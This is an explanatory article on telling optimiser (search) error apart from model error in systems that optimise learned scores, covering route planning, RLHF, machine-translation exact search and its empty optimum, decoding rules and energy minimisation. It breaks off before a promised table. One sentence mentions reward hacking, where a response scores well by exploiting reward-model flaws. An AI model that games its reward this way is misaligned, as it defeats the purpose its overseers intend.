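# Separating optimiser error from model error when optimising learned objectives

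## Two ways an optimised score can go wrong

Many AI systems produce their outputs in two stages. A model first learns from data how to score any candidate output, and an optimiser then looks for a candidate with a high score. Speech recognisers and translation programs work this way, and developers train chatbots with a version of the same method. When an output is bad, the optimiser may have missed the highest-scoring candidate, or the model may have scored a worse candidate above a better one. The review *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) uses the standard names for these faults, calling the first a search error and the second a model error. More computing power can fix a search error, but it doesn't fix a model error and sometimes makes the output worse.

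Route planning is an everyday example. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a system that learns a reward for every road segment from about 110 million recorded trips, stores the rewards, and runs a graph search for the route with the highest total. That search can be exact. Dijkstra's algorithm, the textbook method for shortest paths, is guaranteed to find the best route, so a bad route can only come from the rewards. The paper shows one such case in Nottingham. The map data listed a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate never closes, and the resulting low reward led to a long, narrow detour. A larger reward model with a separate parameter for each segment removed the detour, which more searching could not have done, because it learned from the trips to give the gated segment a large positive reward.

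The learned score is the proxy objective. The true objective is what the designer wants, here a route that the driver would choose. The two can differ noticeably even in a well-engineered system. In the Google Maps study, the best route under the final worldwide rewards matched the driver's whole route on 49.6% of test trips, against 42.8% under the hand-tuned baseline costs. None of the remaining mismatch comes from stopping the search too early, though some surely comes from drivers who took odd routes.

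### Policies and reward models

Researchers who work on language models and robots call the system being optimised a policy, and describe it as a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is usually a whole response. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes J(π) for the expected return of a policy π, meaning the average total reward it collects.

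A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number rating how good the response is. Developers usually train it on human comparisons between pairs of responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers teach a language model to follow instructions, train a reward model on people's preferences, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. The textbook calls the reward signal in this procedure "at best a proxy objective".

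Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the usual algorithm for the last step. Like other policy-gradient methods, it samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. According to a statistical review with the same title as the textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), PPO dominated the early large RLHF systems because it could use a learned reward while limiting how far the policy drifted.

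Best-of-n needs no training. It draws n responses from a policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that this procedure is itself a policy, because it takes a prompt and returns a response with some randomness. The paper also notes that a larger n raises both the reward-model score and the risk of reward hacking, in which a response scores well by exploiting a flaw in the reward model.

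Most versions of RLHF charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For two policies and a prompt x it is

KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) = Σ π₁(y|x) · log[ π₁(y|x) / π₂(y|x) ],

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A policy identical to its starting point has a divergence of zero. One that drops half of the original probability and doubles the rest has moved by log 2, or about 0.69 nats. RLHF then maximises the expected reward minus β times this divergence, and a larger β holds the policy closer to where it began.

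With such a penalty, the proxy could be either the reward alone or the reward minus the penalty, and measuring optimiser error requires choosing one first. A closed formula gives the policy that exactly maximises the penalised objective, but that policy can still collect much less reward than another policy would.

### Splitting the loss in two

Write r for the proxy objective and J for the true one, with higher values better in both. Let a be the output that the optimiser found, b the exact optimum of the proxy, and c the true optimum. When the object of interest is a policy, a, b and c are policies. The true loss is how far a falls short of c, and it splits as follows:

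J(c) − J(a) = [J(c) − J(b)] + [J(b) − J(a)].

The first bracket is the model error, the loss that would remain if the optimiser were perfect. It is never negative, because no output scores higher than c under J. The second bracket is the optimiser error, which can be positive or negative. If b is a bad output whose learned score is too high, an optimiser that misses b may find something better. The total loss cannot be negative, so poor search can at most cancel the model error.

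The score gap, r(b) − r(a), is a separate quantity that measures how far the optimiser fell short of the maximum proxy score. By the definition of b, it is never negative, and it is zero exactly when a is an optimum of the proxy.

Invented numbers, loosely based on the Nottingham case, show how the quantities can differ. A planner chooses among four routes. The gated road is the best route, but the narrow lane has the highest learned score. Each row covers one route and gives the quantities for a planner that returns it.

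| Route returned | Proxy score | True value | Model error | Optimiser's contribution | True loss | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow lane | 9 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Main road | 7 | 6 | 7 | −3 | 4 | 2 |
| Gated road | 4 | 10 | 7 | −7 | 0 | 5 |
| Farm track | 2 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 7 |

The model error is 7 in every row because it depends on the proxy and not on what the optimiser does. A perfect search returns the narrow lane and loses 7, while an imperfect one that stops at the main road loses only 4. The planner that returns the gated road gives perfect service because two large errors cancel, so a better search algorithm would make its service worse. The score gap is a poor guide to the outcome, since a gap of 5 goes with the best outcome and a gap of 7 with the worst. The gap also depends on the proxy's units, so doubling every score doubles the gap without changing any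 route.

Operations researchers reached the first bracket from a different starting point. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) considers problems in which a model predicts costs, such as travel times, and a solver finds the decision with the lowest predicted cost. It defines the SPO loss as the true cost of that decision minus the lowest possible true cost. With an exact solver, the optimiser adds no error, so the SPO loss is entirely model error.

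One of their examples shows that inaccurate predictions can still lead to the right decisions. A traveller chooses between two roads whose costs vary with a single observed feature, and the data consist of 20 past observations. Straight lines fitted by least squares follow the observed costs closely but cross in the wrong place, so the traveller takes the wrong road for a range of feature values. Lines fitted to the SPO loss look nothing like the data, but they cross in the right place and lead to the right road in all 20 cases. A proxy can therefore be wrong about nearly every value and still have no model error, provided that its optimum is in the right place. A proxy whose errors are small on average can still do serious harm if it is wrong about the option it ranks highest.

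If several outputs share the highest proxy score, b could be any of them, and J(b) depends on the choice, so we need a rule for breaking ties. Elmachtoub and Grigas show the problem with using the best of the tied decisions. A model that predicts a cost of zero for everything makes every decision optimal, including the true best, so its loss is zero although it has learned nothing. They therefore use the worst of the tied decisions. *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2026) uses the same worst-case rule for a production-planning problem in which ties arise because any quantity within an interval around demand avoids a penalty. In the two-bracket accounting, the rule changes how the loss is split between the brackets but not the total, because J(b) cancels in the sum.

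### Testing the search with a known better output

The accounting requires knowing b and c, which are usually unknown. If English has 50,000 words, there are 50,000 to the power N possible sentences of N words, and no program can score them all. Andrew Ng's *Machine Learning Yearning* (2022), a draft book of practical advice, proposes an easier check called the optimization verification test, which needs only one output known to be better than the system's own.

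Suppose a program translates Chinese into English by searching for the sentence with the highest learned probability. When it returns a wrong translation, a person supplies a correct one, and the developer computes the learned score of both. If the correct translation scores higher, the scoring model ranked the pair properly and the search failed to find the better sentence, so the developer should work on the search. If the correct translation scores the same or lower, the developer should work on the scoring model. Repeating this over many mistakes shows which part is more worth improving. In Ng's example, 95% of the errors come from the scoring function and 5% from the search, so even a much better search would remove only about 5% of the errors.

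The comparison works with any output that is better than the optimiser's, even if it is not the best possible one. Ng's second example is a helicopter that learns to land with its engine off, a manoeuvre that human pilots practise for emergencies. Engineers write a reward function that gives a trajectory perhaps −1,000 for a crash and a positive reward for a safe landing, depending on how smooth it is. A reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for a trajectory with a high reward, but its landings are rougher than a human pilot's. The engineers compute the reward of the pilot's trajectory. If it is higher than that of the algorithm's trajectory, the algorithm has failed to maximise the reward. Otherwise, the reward function rates a worse landing at least as highly as a better one.

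In *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, lecture slides on the same helicopter, Ng adds a third possible cause of failure, which is an error in the simulator where the algorithm learns. If a controller flies well in simulation but badly in the air, the simulator is probably wrong. The engineers should rule this out before they compare rewards.

In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter version of the test on simulated robots. Their planners use a world model, a network that predicts what a sequence of actions will lead to. A plan's score is the distance between its predicted outcome and an image of the goal, so lower is better. The optimiser samples 300 plans, keeps the 10 best, samples again around them, and repeats. Each task had a plan known to work, taken from a recorded demonstration or a scripted solution. The researchers counted a failure as a search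 failure if the known plan scored better than every candidate they compared it with, and as a scoring failure otherwise.

On PushT, a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, 17 of the 20 failures in the development set were search failures. To check this, the researchers took 900 of the 9,000 candidates that the optimiser had evaluated for each task and ran them in the simulator. In the other three failures, the 900 included a working plan, but the cost had ranked a bad plan above it. On Metaworld, a set of manipulation tasks, all 67 failures of the same type of world model were scoring failures. The fault resembles Ng's third suspect. The cost ranked a random success ahead of a random failure 94% of the time when applied to real outcomes, but only 54% of the time, close to chance, when applied to the world model's predictions.

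The diagnosis had some predictive value. A search four times larger raised successes on PushT from 62 to 70 of 96. On Metaworld it lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, but successes went from 45 to 43. The results were less clear with a second world model. Successes rose from 68 to 70 on PushT and from 27 to 34 on Metaworld, though chance could explain the Metaworld increase.

Neither verdict of the test fully explains what went wrong. Suppose first that the known better output, y, scores higher than the system's output, a. The search has then certainly failed, because a perfect search would return the highest-scoring output, b, which scores at least as high as y. The score gap between b and a is at least r(y) − r(a). But b may be a third output that scores higher than y and is worse than both y and a. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a search label does not guarantee that a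 larger search will succeed.

If y scores lower than a, the proxy has put the pair in the wrong order, which is a fault in the model. The search may have failed too, since b may score far above both. Ng's inference from 95% and 5% is sound if each input has a single correct output, because an exact search could then never return that output while a scores higher. But a Chinese sentence has many good translations. The reference translation y could score below the system's output a, while another translation, better than either, has the highest score of all. In that case b and c are the same sentence, so the model error is zero and the whole loss comes from the search, but the test would lead the developer to repair the model.

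Jia and colleagues repeated their test with other successful plans in place of the known solution. The label changed in none of the 20 PushT failures and in one of the 50 on Metaworld. This is reassuring for those tasks, but the test covered only plans that somebody had already found.

Settling the question requires knowing the highest score the proxy can give. If U is a guaranteed upper bound on that score, the score gap is at most U − r(a), and if U equals r(a), the search has succeeded. The bound doesn't reveal J(b), the true value of the proxy's optimum, and a small score gap may hide a large difference in true value. An exact solver, an algorithm guaranteed to return the proxy's optimum, supplies b so that people can judge it. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built one for machine translation and found that the optimiser's contribution was negative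 on a large scale, with search errors often keeping users from receiving the empty translation that the model scored highest.

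## Exact search in machine translation and other text generation

A translation program normally can't tell whether the sentence it found is the one with the highest score. It writes from left to right, one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step a neural network gives a probability to every possible next token, based on the source sentence x and the tokens written so far. One of the options is a stop symbol that ends the sentence. The score of a complete translation y is its log-probability,

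log P(y|x) = Σ log P(yⱼ | y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁, x),

where the sum runs over all the tokens, including the stop symbol. This score is the proxy objective, and the true objective is the quality of the translation. Researchers call the highest-scoring output the mode of the distribution.

Scoring every possible sentence is infeasible, and probably no fast method can find the most probable sentence for every model. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that this problem is NP-hard, so a method that was fast for every model would also quickly solve a large class of logical problems that have no known fast method. The proof constructs a model that writes m random bits, which represent the true-or-false values of the m variables in a logical formula. If the values satisfy the formula, the model stops. Otherwise, it writes one more random symbol before stopping, which halves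 the probability of the output. Therefore, whenever the formula has a solution, the most probable output contains one. Models trained on real text are often much easier to search than this artificial one.

### Greedy search and beam search

The simplest method, greedy search, takes the most probable token at every step. Developers still use it widely, according to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, although it can miss a probable sentence that begins with a less probable word. Beam search keeps several unfinished translations. It extends each by every possible token, keeps the n highest-scoring results, and repeats until the best one ends in the stop symbol. The beam size is n, and greedy search is the case n = 1. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) reports that production translation systems still normally use beam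 sizes of 4 to 10.

An invented example shows how a larger beam can make the output worse. Suppose a program translates the German greeting "Guten Morgen" and its model gives nonzero probability to only seven outputs.

| Output | Probability |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.20 |
| Good morning | 0.19 |
| Good day | 0.18 |
| Morning | 0.16 |
| Hello | 0.11 |
| Hello there | 0.11 |
| Good | 0.05 |

The outputs that begin with "Good" have a combined probability of 0.42, and those that begin with "Hello" have 0.22. Greedy search picks "Good" and then "morning". A beam of size 2 keeps "Good" and "Hello" after the first step, drops the empty translation, and also ends with "Good morning". A beam of size 3 keeps the empty translation as well. At the next step this is the best candidate, with a probability of 0.20, so the search stops and returns it. Similar behaviour recurs in real systems, and researchers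 call it the beam search curse.

### How the exact search works

Stahlberg and Byrne's solver relies on the fact that a sentence's log-probability can only fall as the sentence grows, because each new token multiplies its probability by a number below one. If an unfinished translation already has a lower log-probability than some complete translation, no translation that begins with it can be the optimum.

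The algorithm first runs beam search and uses the score of its output as a threshold. It then builds translations token by token using depth-first search, following one beginning as far as it can before turning to the next. If a beginning scores below the threshold, the algorithm drops it and every sentence that starts with it. If a complete translation scores above the threshold, its score becomes the new threshold. At each point the algorithm tries the stop symbol first, because an early complete translation may raise the threshold and save work later. When no beginnings are left, the last translation to have set the threshold is the global optimum.

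In the "Guten Morgen" example, beam search with a beam size of 2 sets the initial threshold at 0.19. The exact search first tries the stop symbol, finds the empty translation at 0.20, and raises the threshold to that value. It then extends "Good", which has a probability of 0.42, but stopping there gives 0.05, "Good morning" gives 0.19 and "Good day" gives 0.18, all below the threshold. "Hello" is above the threshold at 0.22, but neither of its two completions is. "Morning" is already below it, so the search can skip all its continuations. This proves that the empty translation is the optimum. The score gap of "Good morning" is log 0.20 − log 0.19, or about 0.05 nats, even though it is a perfect translation and the optimum is empty.

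### The empty translation

Stahlberg and Byrne used the three kinds of search to translate 2,169 English sentences from a 2015 news test set into German with a Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by comparing its short word sequences with those in a human translation. The last column, calculated from the BLEU scores, is the optimiser error from the two-bracket accounting, J(b) − J(a), where b is the exact optimum and a is the output of the search in that row.

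| Search | BLEU | Search errors | Empty translations | Optimiser's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0.0% | −27.2 |
| Beam size 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0.0% | −28.2 |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.0% | 51.8% | 0 |

Beam search scores 28.2 BLEU points higher than exact search because it fails to find the translation the model rates most probable. If we take the human translation as the true optimum, with a BLEU score of 100, the model error is 97.9 points, the optimiser error is −28.2 and the total loss under beam search is 69.7. The model error and total loss are too pessimistic, since a second human translator who chose different words would also score far below 100. The optimiser error doesn't depend on that ceiling.

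Even with a beam size of 100, beam search missed the optimum for 53.6% of the sentences, and it took ten times as long as with a beam size of 10. Better models had empty optima less often, but the strongest system in the study, a larger Transformer that scored 31.7 BLEU with beam search, still had them for 25.8% of the sentences. Long sentences were affected most, and the original model's optimum was empty for almost every source sentence of more than 40 tokens.

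When the researchers ruled out empty translations by requiring each translation to be longer than a quarter of its source, many of the optima moved to between 30% and 50% of the source length. The model gives too much probability to short outputs in general, and the empty translation is the extreme case.

The researchers then tried two ways of removing length from the comparison. In one, they searched exactly among translations of the same length as beam search's. In the other, they divided each score by the translation's length, a common correction called length normalisation. With this correction, a longer sentence can score higher than its own beginning, so the algorithm needs a separate threshold for each length and takes more time. The researchers report these results for 48.3% of the test set. Those sentences are easier for exact search, which scores 27.2 on them without any correction.

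| Proxy objective | BLEU, exact search | BLEU, beam size 10 | Optimiser's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 27.2 | 37.0 | −9.8 |
| Log-probability, at the length beam search chose | 37.0 | 37.0 | 0.0 |
| Log-probability divided by length | 36.4 | 36.3 | +0.1 |

Once length is controlled, search errors make no meaningful difference to the score. With length normalisation, exact search scores 36.4, against 37.0 for ordinary beam search. Stahlberg and Byrne rightly conclude from this gap that length normalisation doesn't repair the underlying model, but the gap is only 0.6 points, and normalisation removed a loss of more than 9. Exact search scored 37.9 when given the length of the human translation, so most of the harm on these sentences came from choosing the wrong length.

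### Tasks with one right answer

Morphological inflection, the task of producing the right form of a word, usually has only one correct output, whereas translation has many. For example, the genitive plural of the German *Bruder* is *Brüder*. In *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021) trained models to spell out inflected words in 90 languages and found the exact optima with Dijkstra's algorithm. The algorithm works here because a word's score only falls as the word gets longer.

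Greedy search missed the Transformer's optimum for only 0.68% of the words, and a beam of size 10 never missed it. The optimum was never empty. Accuracy was 90.34% with greedy search and 90.37% with exact search, so optimiser error lowered accuracy by 0.03 percentage points and model error accounted for the other 9.63. A neural version of the hidden Markov model was slightly more accurate with greedy search (86.03%) than with exact search (85.60%). Its optimum was empty for 2.03% of the words overall and for 8.65% in languages with fewer than 1,000 training examples. In Zarma, a West African language with 56 examples, it was empty for 81.25%.

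Forster and colleagues offer two explanations for the contrast with translation and do not choose between them. If a sentence has thousands of good translations, each can have only a small share of the probability, and a single bad output may be more probable than any of them. Alternatively, the translation models may have had too little data, as with Zarma, and learning to translate may take far more examples than anyone can collect.

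In speech recognition, too, the right answer is nearly fixed and the model seems to be the main problem. Koch, Zeyer and colleagues (*Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition*, 2025) studied networks that read a speech recogniser's rough transcript and write a corrected one. On four sets of recorded audiobooks, they counted search errors in fewer than 1% of the sentences and model errors in 19% to 40%, depending on the recordings and the search method.

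Unlike the translation study, this one had no exact solver, so the researchers counted a search error only if the correct transcript scored higher than the system's output, the same comparison as in the optimization verification test. They acknowledge in a footnote that this misses some search errors, since nobody knows the highest possible score. They still infer that their search usually finds the most probable transcript, which the count alone can't show. Widening the correction network's beam from 1 to 64 lowered the word error rate on the hardest recordings from 4.70% to 4.46%. This shows no sign of a beam search curse and gives some indirect support for the view that better search does no harm here.

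Search errors clearly harm product recommendation, where finding the most probable items is a sensible goal. Some recommenders use a language model to generate the names of items a customer may want, and use beam search to look for the most probable ones. *BEAR* (2026) shows that beam search often discards a correct item because its first tokens score poorly, even though the full name has a high probability.

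### Exact optima of larger language models

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, extended the depth-first algorithm to language models with 7 billion parameters by reducing the memory it needs. They searched for the exact optimum of five models, including LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose language model, and Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of it trained to follow instructions. These three received the same 1,000 instructions.

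| Model | Task | Empty optimum |
|---|---|---|
| MarianMT | Chinese–English translation | 57.7% |
| GPT-2, 345 million parameters | Completing short stories | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | Following instructions | 70.7% |
| Alpaca | Following instructions | 16.0% |
| Guanaco | Following instructions | 7.7% |

The problem therefore isn't specific to translation, and it persisted in a larger model. The 70.7% rate for LLaMA-7B calls for some caution, because that model hadn't been trained to follow instructions and may often predict that the text ends where the prompt does. Training on full responses cut the rate sharply, but other bad optima appeared. Alpaca's optimum was a placeholder for "no output" on 46 prompts, and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt.

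These results support the explanation based on the number of good outputs. Most prompts for which LLaMA-7B had a non-empty optimum asked for a fact with a single answer, while the prompts with an empty optimum under Alpaca and Guanaco were generally more open-ended. In translation, longer sources had empty optima more often, even though the probability of the empty translation fell as the source grew. The probability of each good translation must have fallen faster, as expected if the number of good translations rises steeply with length.

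To look beyond the empty translations, the researchers searched for the most probable output of a fixed length. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the most probable 4-token output was "Four people died" and the most probable 12-token output was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." The 12-token output has a log-probability of −9.60, against −7.91 for the empty translation, so the empty translation is about five times as probable. Almost all the fixed-length outputs they inspected were fluent and on topic if the length allowed a full sentence. The search required so much computation that they tested lengths only up to 12 tokens, which is too short for most real translations.

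For realistic lengths, a classifier (a small network that predicted how many tokens were still to come) guided beam search, and the baseline was ordinary beam search forced to stop at the same length. With a beam size of 5 and the length of the human translation, the guided version found the more probable output for 62.5% of the sentences, and the ordinary version for 26.4%. BLEU was almost the same, at 17.3 and 17.4, but BLEURT, a learned measure that is more sensitive to meaning, rose from 59.9 to 63.9, so once the length was right, finding more probable translations gave better ones by this measure.

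### When the most probable output is the wrong target

Even a model that matches its training data perfectly can give bad texts the highest probability, so a bad output from exact search does not always mean that the model learned the distribution badly. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a model that writes abstracts for a scientific paper, where 2¹⁰⁰ different abstracts would be equally good. Suppose that noise replaces a fraction ε of the training examples with one of ten bad texts. A model that learns this distribution exactly gives each good abstract a probability of (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰ and each bad text a probability of ε/10. The bad texts become the most probable outputs once ε exceeds about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion is bad, exact search returns a bad text, while sampling produces one only about once in a trillion tries. The threshold is much higher when there are fewer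 good outputs. For a short sentence with 20 good translations, it is one third.

The fault here lies in the decision rule, the instruction to return the most probable output. In the two-bracket accounting, it counts as model error, because it remains when the search is perfect. One can split that bracket further. Let b* be the most probable output under the distribution that a perfect model would learn. Then

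J(c) − J(b) = [J(c) − J(b*)] + [J(b*) − J(b)].

The first bracket is the loss from the decision rule, and the second is the loss from imperfect learning, which could be negative. In the abstracts example, the decision rule causes the whole loss. Nobody knows b* for real translation, so the 97.9 BLEU points of model error in the 2019 experiment could be any mixture of the two.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, attribute much of the problem to the decision rule. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, in both directions, and sampled translations by drawing each token from the model's own probabilities. The samples matched human translations fairly well in length and vocabulary, while the outputs of beam search were usually too short. The models also spread their probability over many translations. On the Nepali and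 Sinhala test sets, 1,000 samples covered less than 1% of the total probability on average, and they included the output of beam search for only 4.8% to 8.4% of the sentences. For most sentences, the empty translation never appeared in 1,000 samples, and where it did, it appeared 1.2 times on average.

They conclude that the mode is "essentially arbitrary" because it carries so little probability, but this doesn't quite follow. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. In 100 tosses the most probable sequence is all heads, but it occurs only once in about 38,000 attempts, and a typical sequence has around ten tails. Whether the all-heads sequence is a good one depends on what the tosses represent. If a tail is a word that makes the text less predictable, all heads means flat, repetitive writing. If a tail is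 a spelling mistake, as in an example from Yoshida and colleagues, all heads means a perfect text, while random sampling gives about ten mistakes. The headline about Thailand was also a good translation, even though its probability was only about one in 15,000. The thesis *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that critics should judge a model by its whole distribution, but it looks for a cause of bad modes other than their low probability.

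If the most probable output is the wrong target, beam search may owe less of its success to luck. In *If Beam Search Is the Answer, What Was the Question?*, Meister and colleagues (2020) treat beam search as an exact solution to a different problem. Their objective subtracts a penalty from the log-probability, and the penalty grows when the text contains tokens much less probable than the best available choice. With an infinitely strong penalty, the optimum is exactly the output of greedy search. They suggest that beam search works because it favours text whose information is spread evenly. On this view, many of the search errors in the 2019 experiment count as errors only when measured against log-probability, which was the wrong objective.

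Rusanovsky, Miron and colleagues (2026) provide a clearer case in *LiLiCorr*, because they could have searched exactly and chose not to. Their system uses speculative decoding, in which a small language model drafts several tokens ahead to speed up a large one. The large model checks the draft and discards everything from the first rejected token onwards. The system scores each pair of neighbouring tokens in the draft, and a standard algorithm could find the draft with the highest total score. The researchers choose tokens greedily instead, because the highest-scoring draft may have a worse first token and a better ending, and the ending is useless if the large model rejects the first token. The accepted part of the draft is 7% to 19% longer than with the drafting model they started from, though that gain comes from the whole design, not just the greedy choice.

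### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Eikema and Aziz recommend a different decision rule that uses the whole distribution. Minimum Bayes risk decoding returns the output h with the highest expected utility,

r(h) = Σ P(y|x) · u(y, h),

where the sum runs over all possible translations y, and u(y, h) measures how good h would be if y were the correct answer. The model's own translations take the place of human ones. Returning the most probable output is the special case in which u is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. That choice makes a translation with one word out of place as worthless as a blank.

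In the "Guten Morgen" example, suppose u is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both outputs, and u is 1 when both outputs are empty. "Good morning" gains 0.19 from itself, half of 0.18 from "Good day", and two thirds each of 0.16 and 0.05 from "Morning" and "Good", so its expected utility is 0.42. The empty translation shares no words with the other outputs, so its expected utility is only the 0.20 it gains from itself. With the same distribution as before, the new rule returns the right answer, and a perfect search would no longer be harmful.

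Minimum Bayes risk decoding cannot be computed exactly for real sentences, because both the sum and the set of candidates are far too large. Eikema and Aziz drew 30 samples for each sentence, used them both as candidates and as stand-ins for the correct answer, and measured utility with METEOR, another score for overlap with a reference. Averaged over their test sets, this sampling-based version scored 28.8 METEOR points and beam search scored 28.6, but the difference varied widely by language pair and direction. Minimum Bayes risk decoding gained 3.6 points when translating into Nepali and 4.5 into Sinhala, lost 0.6 to 0.7 in the opposite directions, and lost 2.7 on average between English and German. The comparison also favoured minimum Bayes risk decoding, because METEOR was used both to choose its translations and to evaluate them.

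The 30 samples often included a better translation than the one chosen. A selector with access to the human translation, which always picked the best sample, scored 32.0 points. The search over the 30 candidates is exact because the program compares every pair, so the 3.2-point gap between 28.8 and 32.0 is model error in the new proxy, the estimated utility.

Changing the decision rule can also bring back a form of the original difficulty. *Quality-Aware Self-Correcting Speech Translation on an Edge Device* (2026) uses minimum Bayes risk selection to choose the candidate speech translation that shares the most wording with the others. BLEU, which also measures shared wording, was highest with 10 candidates. COMET, a learned measure of whether the meaning is right, was highest with 3, and larger sets gave smaller gains that could be due to chance. Using more than 3 candidates helped the system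 find agreement in wording, but not a more accurate translation.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Exact search has not kept pace with the growth of language models. The translation systems from 2019 are old, and LLaMA-7B is small by current standards. Recent studies mostly compare beams of different sizes, which can show whether more search helps but can't identify the optimum. In *Reflection-Window Decoding*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked how often greedy search finds the most probable response of a given length to a chat prompt. They used beam search as a substitute for exact search, which they judged would take too much computation even for responses of fewer than 100 tokens. They also proved, under some assumptions about a perfect model, that greedy search can fall short of the optimum only if the model is uncertain about the next token at some point. A low next-token probability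 is therefore a warning sign, although it may only mean that there are several good ways to continue.

In translation, a moderate amount of search is still useful. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) reports that, for translators built on large language models, a beam of size 5 consistently gave better translations than random sampling but was much slower. The value of a wider beam varies with the language. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) tested NLLB-200, a model that covers about 200 languages, on translation from English into 124 of them. A beam of size 7 improved on greedy search for roughly half of those 124 languages.

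Other researchers have tried to improve the score. *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025) trains a translation model so that the log-probabilities of its candidate translations correlate with their quality. After this training, log-probability predicted quality better than some systems built for that purpose. If the correlation also holds among the highest-scoring outputs, more search should lead to better translations.

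*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) separates the effect of the score from that of the search by changing only the score. With beams ranked by the model's own probabilities, widening the beam from 1 to 4 did not change a Qwen model's accuracy, but it lowered a Llama model's by 5.4 percentage points and a Mistral model's by 3.9. When the beams were instead ranked by a process reward model, a network trained to judge the intermediate steps of a solution, the wider beam raised accuracy by 3.4 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Llama and 8.9 for Mistral.

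## Image labelling, tagging and protein structure with guaranteed energy minima

Many tasks have outputs of a fixed size. An image labelling has one label for every pixel, a tagger gives each word of a sentence one grammatical category, and a protein-structure program gives each position in the chain one arrangement of atoms. These outputs can't come out empty, as a translation can. Exact solvers can often find the best-scoring output, so these tasks can show whether exact search does better than approximate search when output length is fixed.

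Researchers in these fields usually write the proxy objective as an energy, and the solver seeks the lowest value. Pletscher and Wulff (2012), in *LPQP for MAP*, use the standard form for a labelling x:

E(x) = Σ θᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ θᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The first sum runs over the parts of the output, and its unary term θᵢ(xᵢ) is the energy added by giving part i the label xᵢ. The second runs over connected pairs of parts, and its pairwise term θᵢⱼ is the energy added by their two labels. In an image, a unary term might be low when a pixel's colour suits the label, and a pairwise term might penalise neighbours with different labels. The model's probability for x is proportional to exp(−E(x)), so the lowest-energy labelling is the most probable. The score gap is the energy of the solver's output minus the lowest possible energy.

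### How a lower bound certifies an optimum

Like sentences, labellings are far too numerous to list. A linear-programming relaxation lets the solver split a part between labels, for example half water and half sky. The fractions for each part must add up to one, and the fractions for each pair must agree with those of its two members. Standard methods can then find the minimum efficiently. Every ordinary labelling is still allowed, so the relaxed minimum is a lower bound on the true one. If the relaxed solution contains no fractions, it is an ordinary labelling and therefore the optimum. Researchers call such a relaxation tight.

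In an example adapted from Kulesza and Pereira's *Structured Learning with Approximate Inference*, an image has three regions. Region 1 can be grass or water, region 2 water or sky, and region 3 sky or grass. The energy has no unary terms, only a penalty of 4 unless regions 1 and 2 are both water, 3 unless regions 2 and 3 are both sky, and 3 unless regions 1 and 3 are both grass. Only one pair can match at a time, so the lowest energy is 6, with regions 1 and 2 both water. The relaxed solution splits each region evenly between its two labels and incurs half of each penalty, for a total energy of 5.

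Suppose an approximate solver labels regions 2 and 3 as sky, with an energy of 7. The bound proves that its score gap is at most 2, and the true gap is 1. A solver that finds the optimum can prove only that its energy is within 1 of the minimum. If the first cost is 10 instead of 4, an even split has an energy of 8 and the relaxed minimum is the ordinary labelling with an energy of 6, so the relaxation is tight and certifies the optimum.

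When the relaxation is loose, a solver can add further constraints or use branch and bound. Branch and bound divides the labellings into groups, for example by fixing one label, computes a lower bound on the energy of each group, and discards any group whose bound is higher than the best energy found so far. Zhou, Wu and Zeng (2014) applied a version of it to protein design in *Computational Protein Design Using AND/OR Branch-and-Bound Search*. On one problem with 2.6 × 10²¹ possible arrangements, the search visited three states and took less than a millisecond. On another with 1.3 × 10²², it had not finished after eight hours. The number of possible outputs is therefore a poor guide to whether exact search is practical.

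### Lowest energy and highest accuracy

Kappes, Batra and colleagues (2014), in *A Comparative Study of Modern Inference Techniques for Structured Discrete Energy Minimization*, ran 32 solvers on 2,453 problems with a limit of one hour each. Most of the problems came from computer vision, but two sets involved proteins. Some of the vision problems assign a label to each pixel or to each superpixel, a small patch of similar pixels. Others divide an image into unnamed regions, match points between two images, or track cells through a video. The exact solvers certified the optimum for every problem in some sets and for none in others, such as the photomontage set. The researchers used the certified optima to measure how far above the minimum energy the faster solvers finished. When they also had correct labellings, they could check whether that gap made the results less accurate.

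Finding the exact energy minimum often didn't improve accuracy. Approximate solvers usually came close to the lowest energy, and on several tasks one of them was more accurate than the exact solver. The table gives the share of correctly labelled pixels for the exact optimum and for the most accurate approximate solver.

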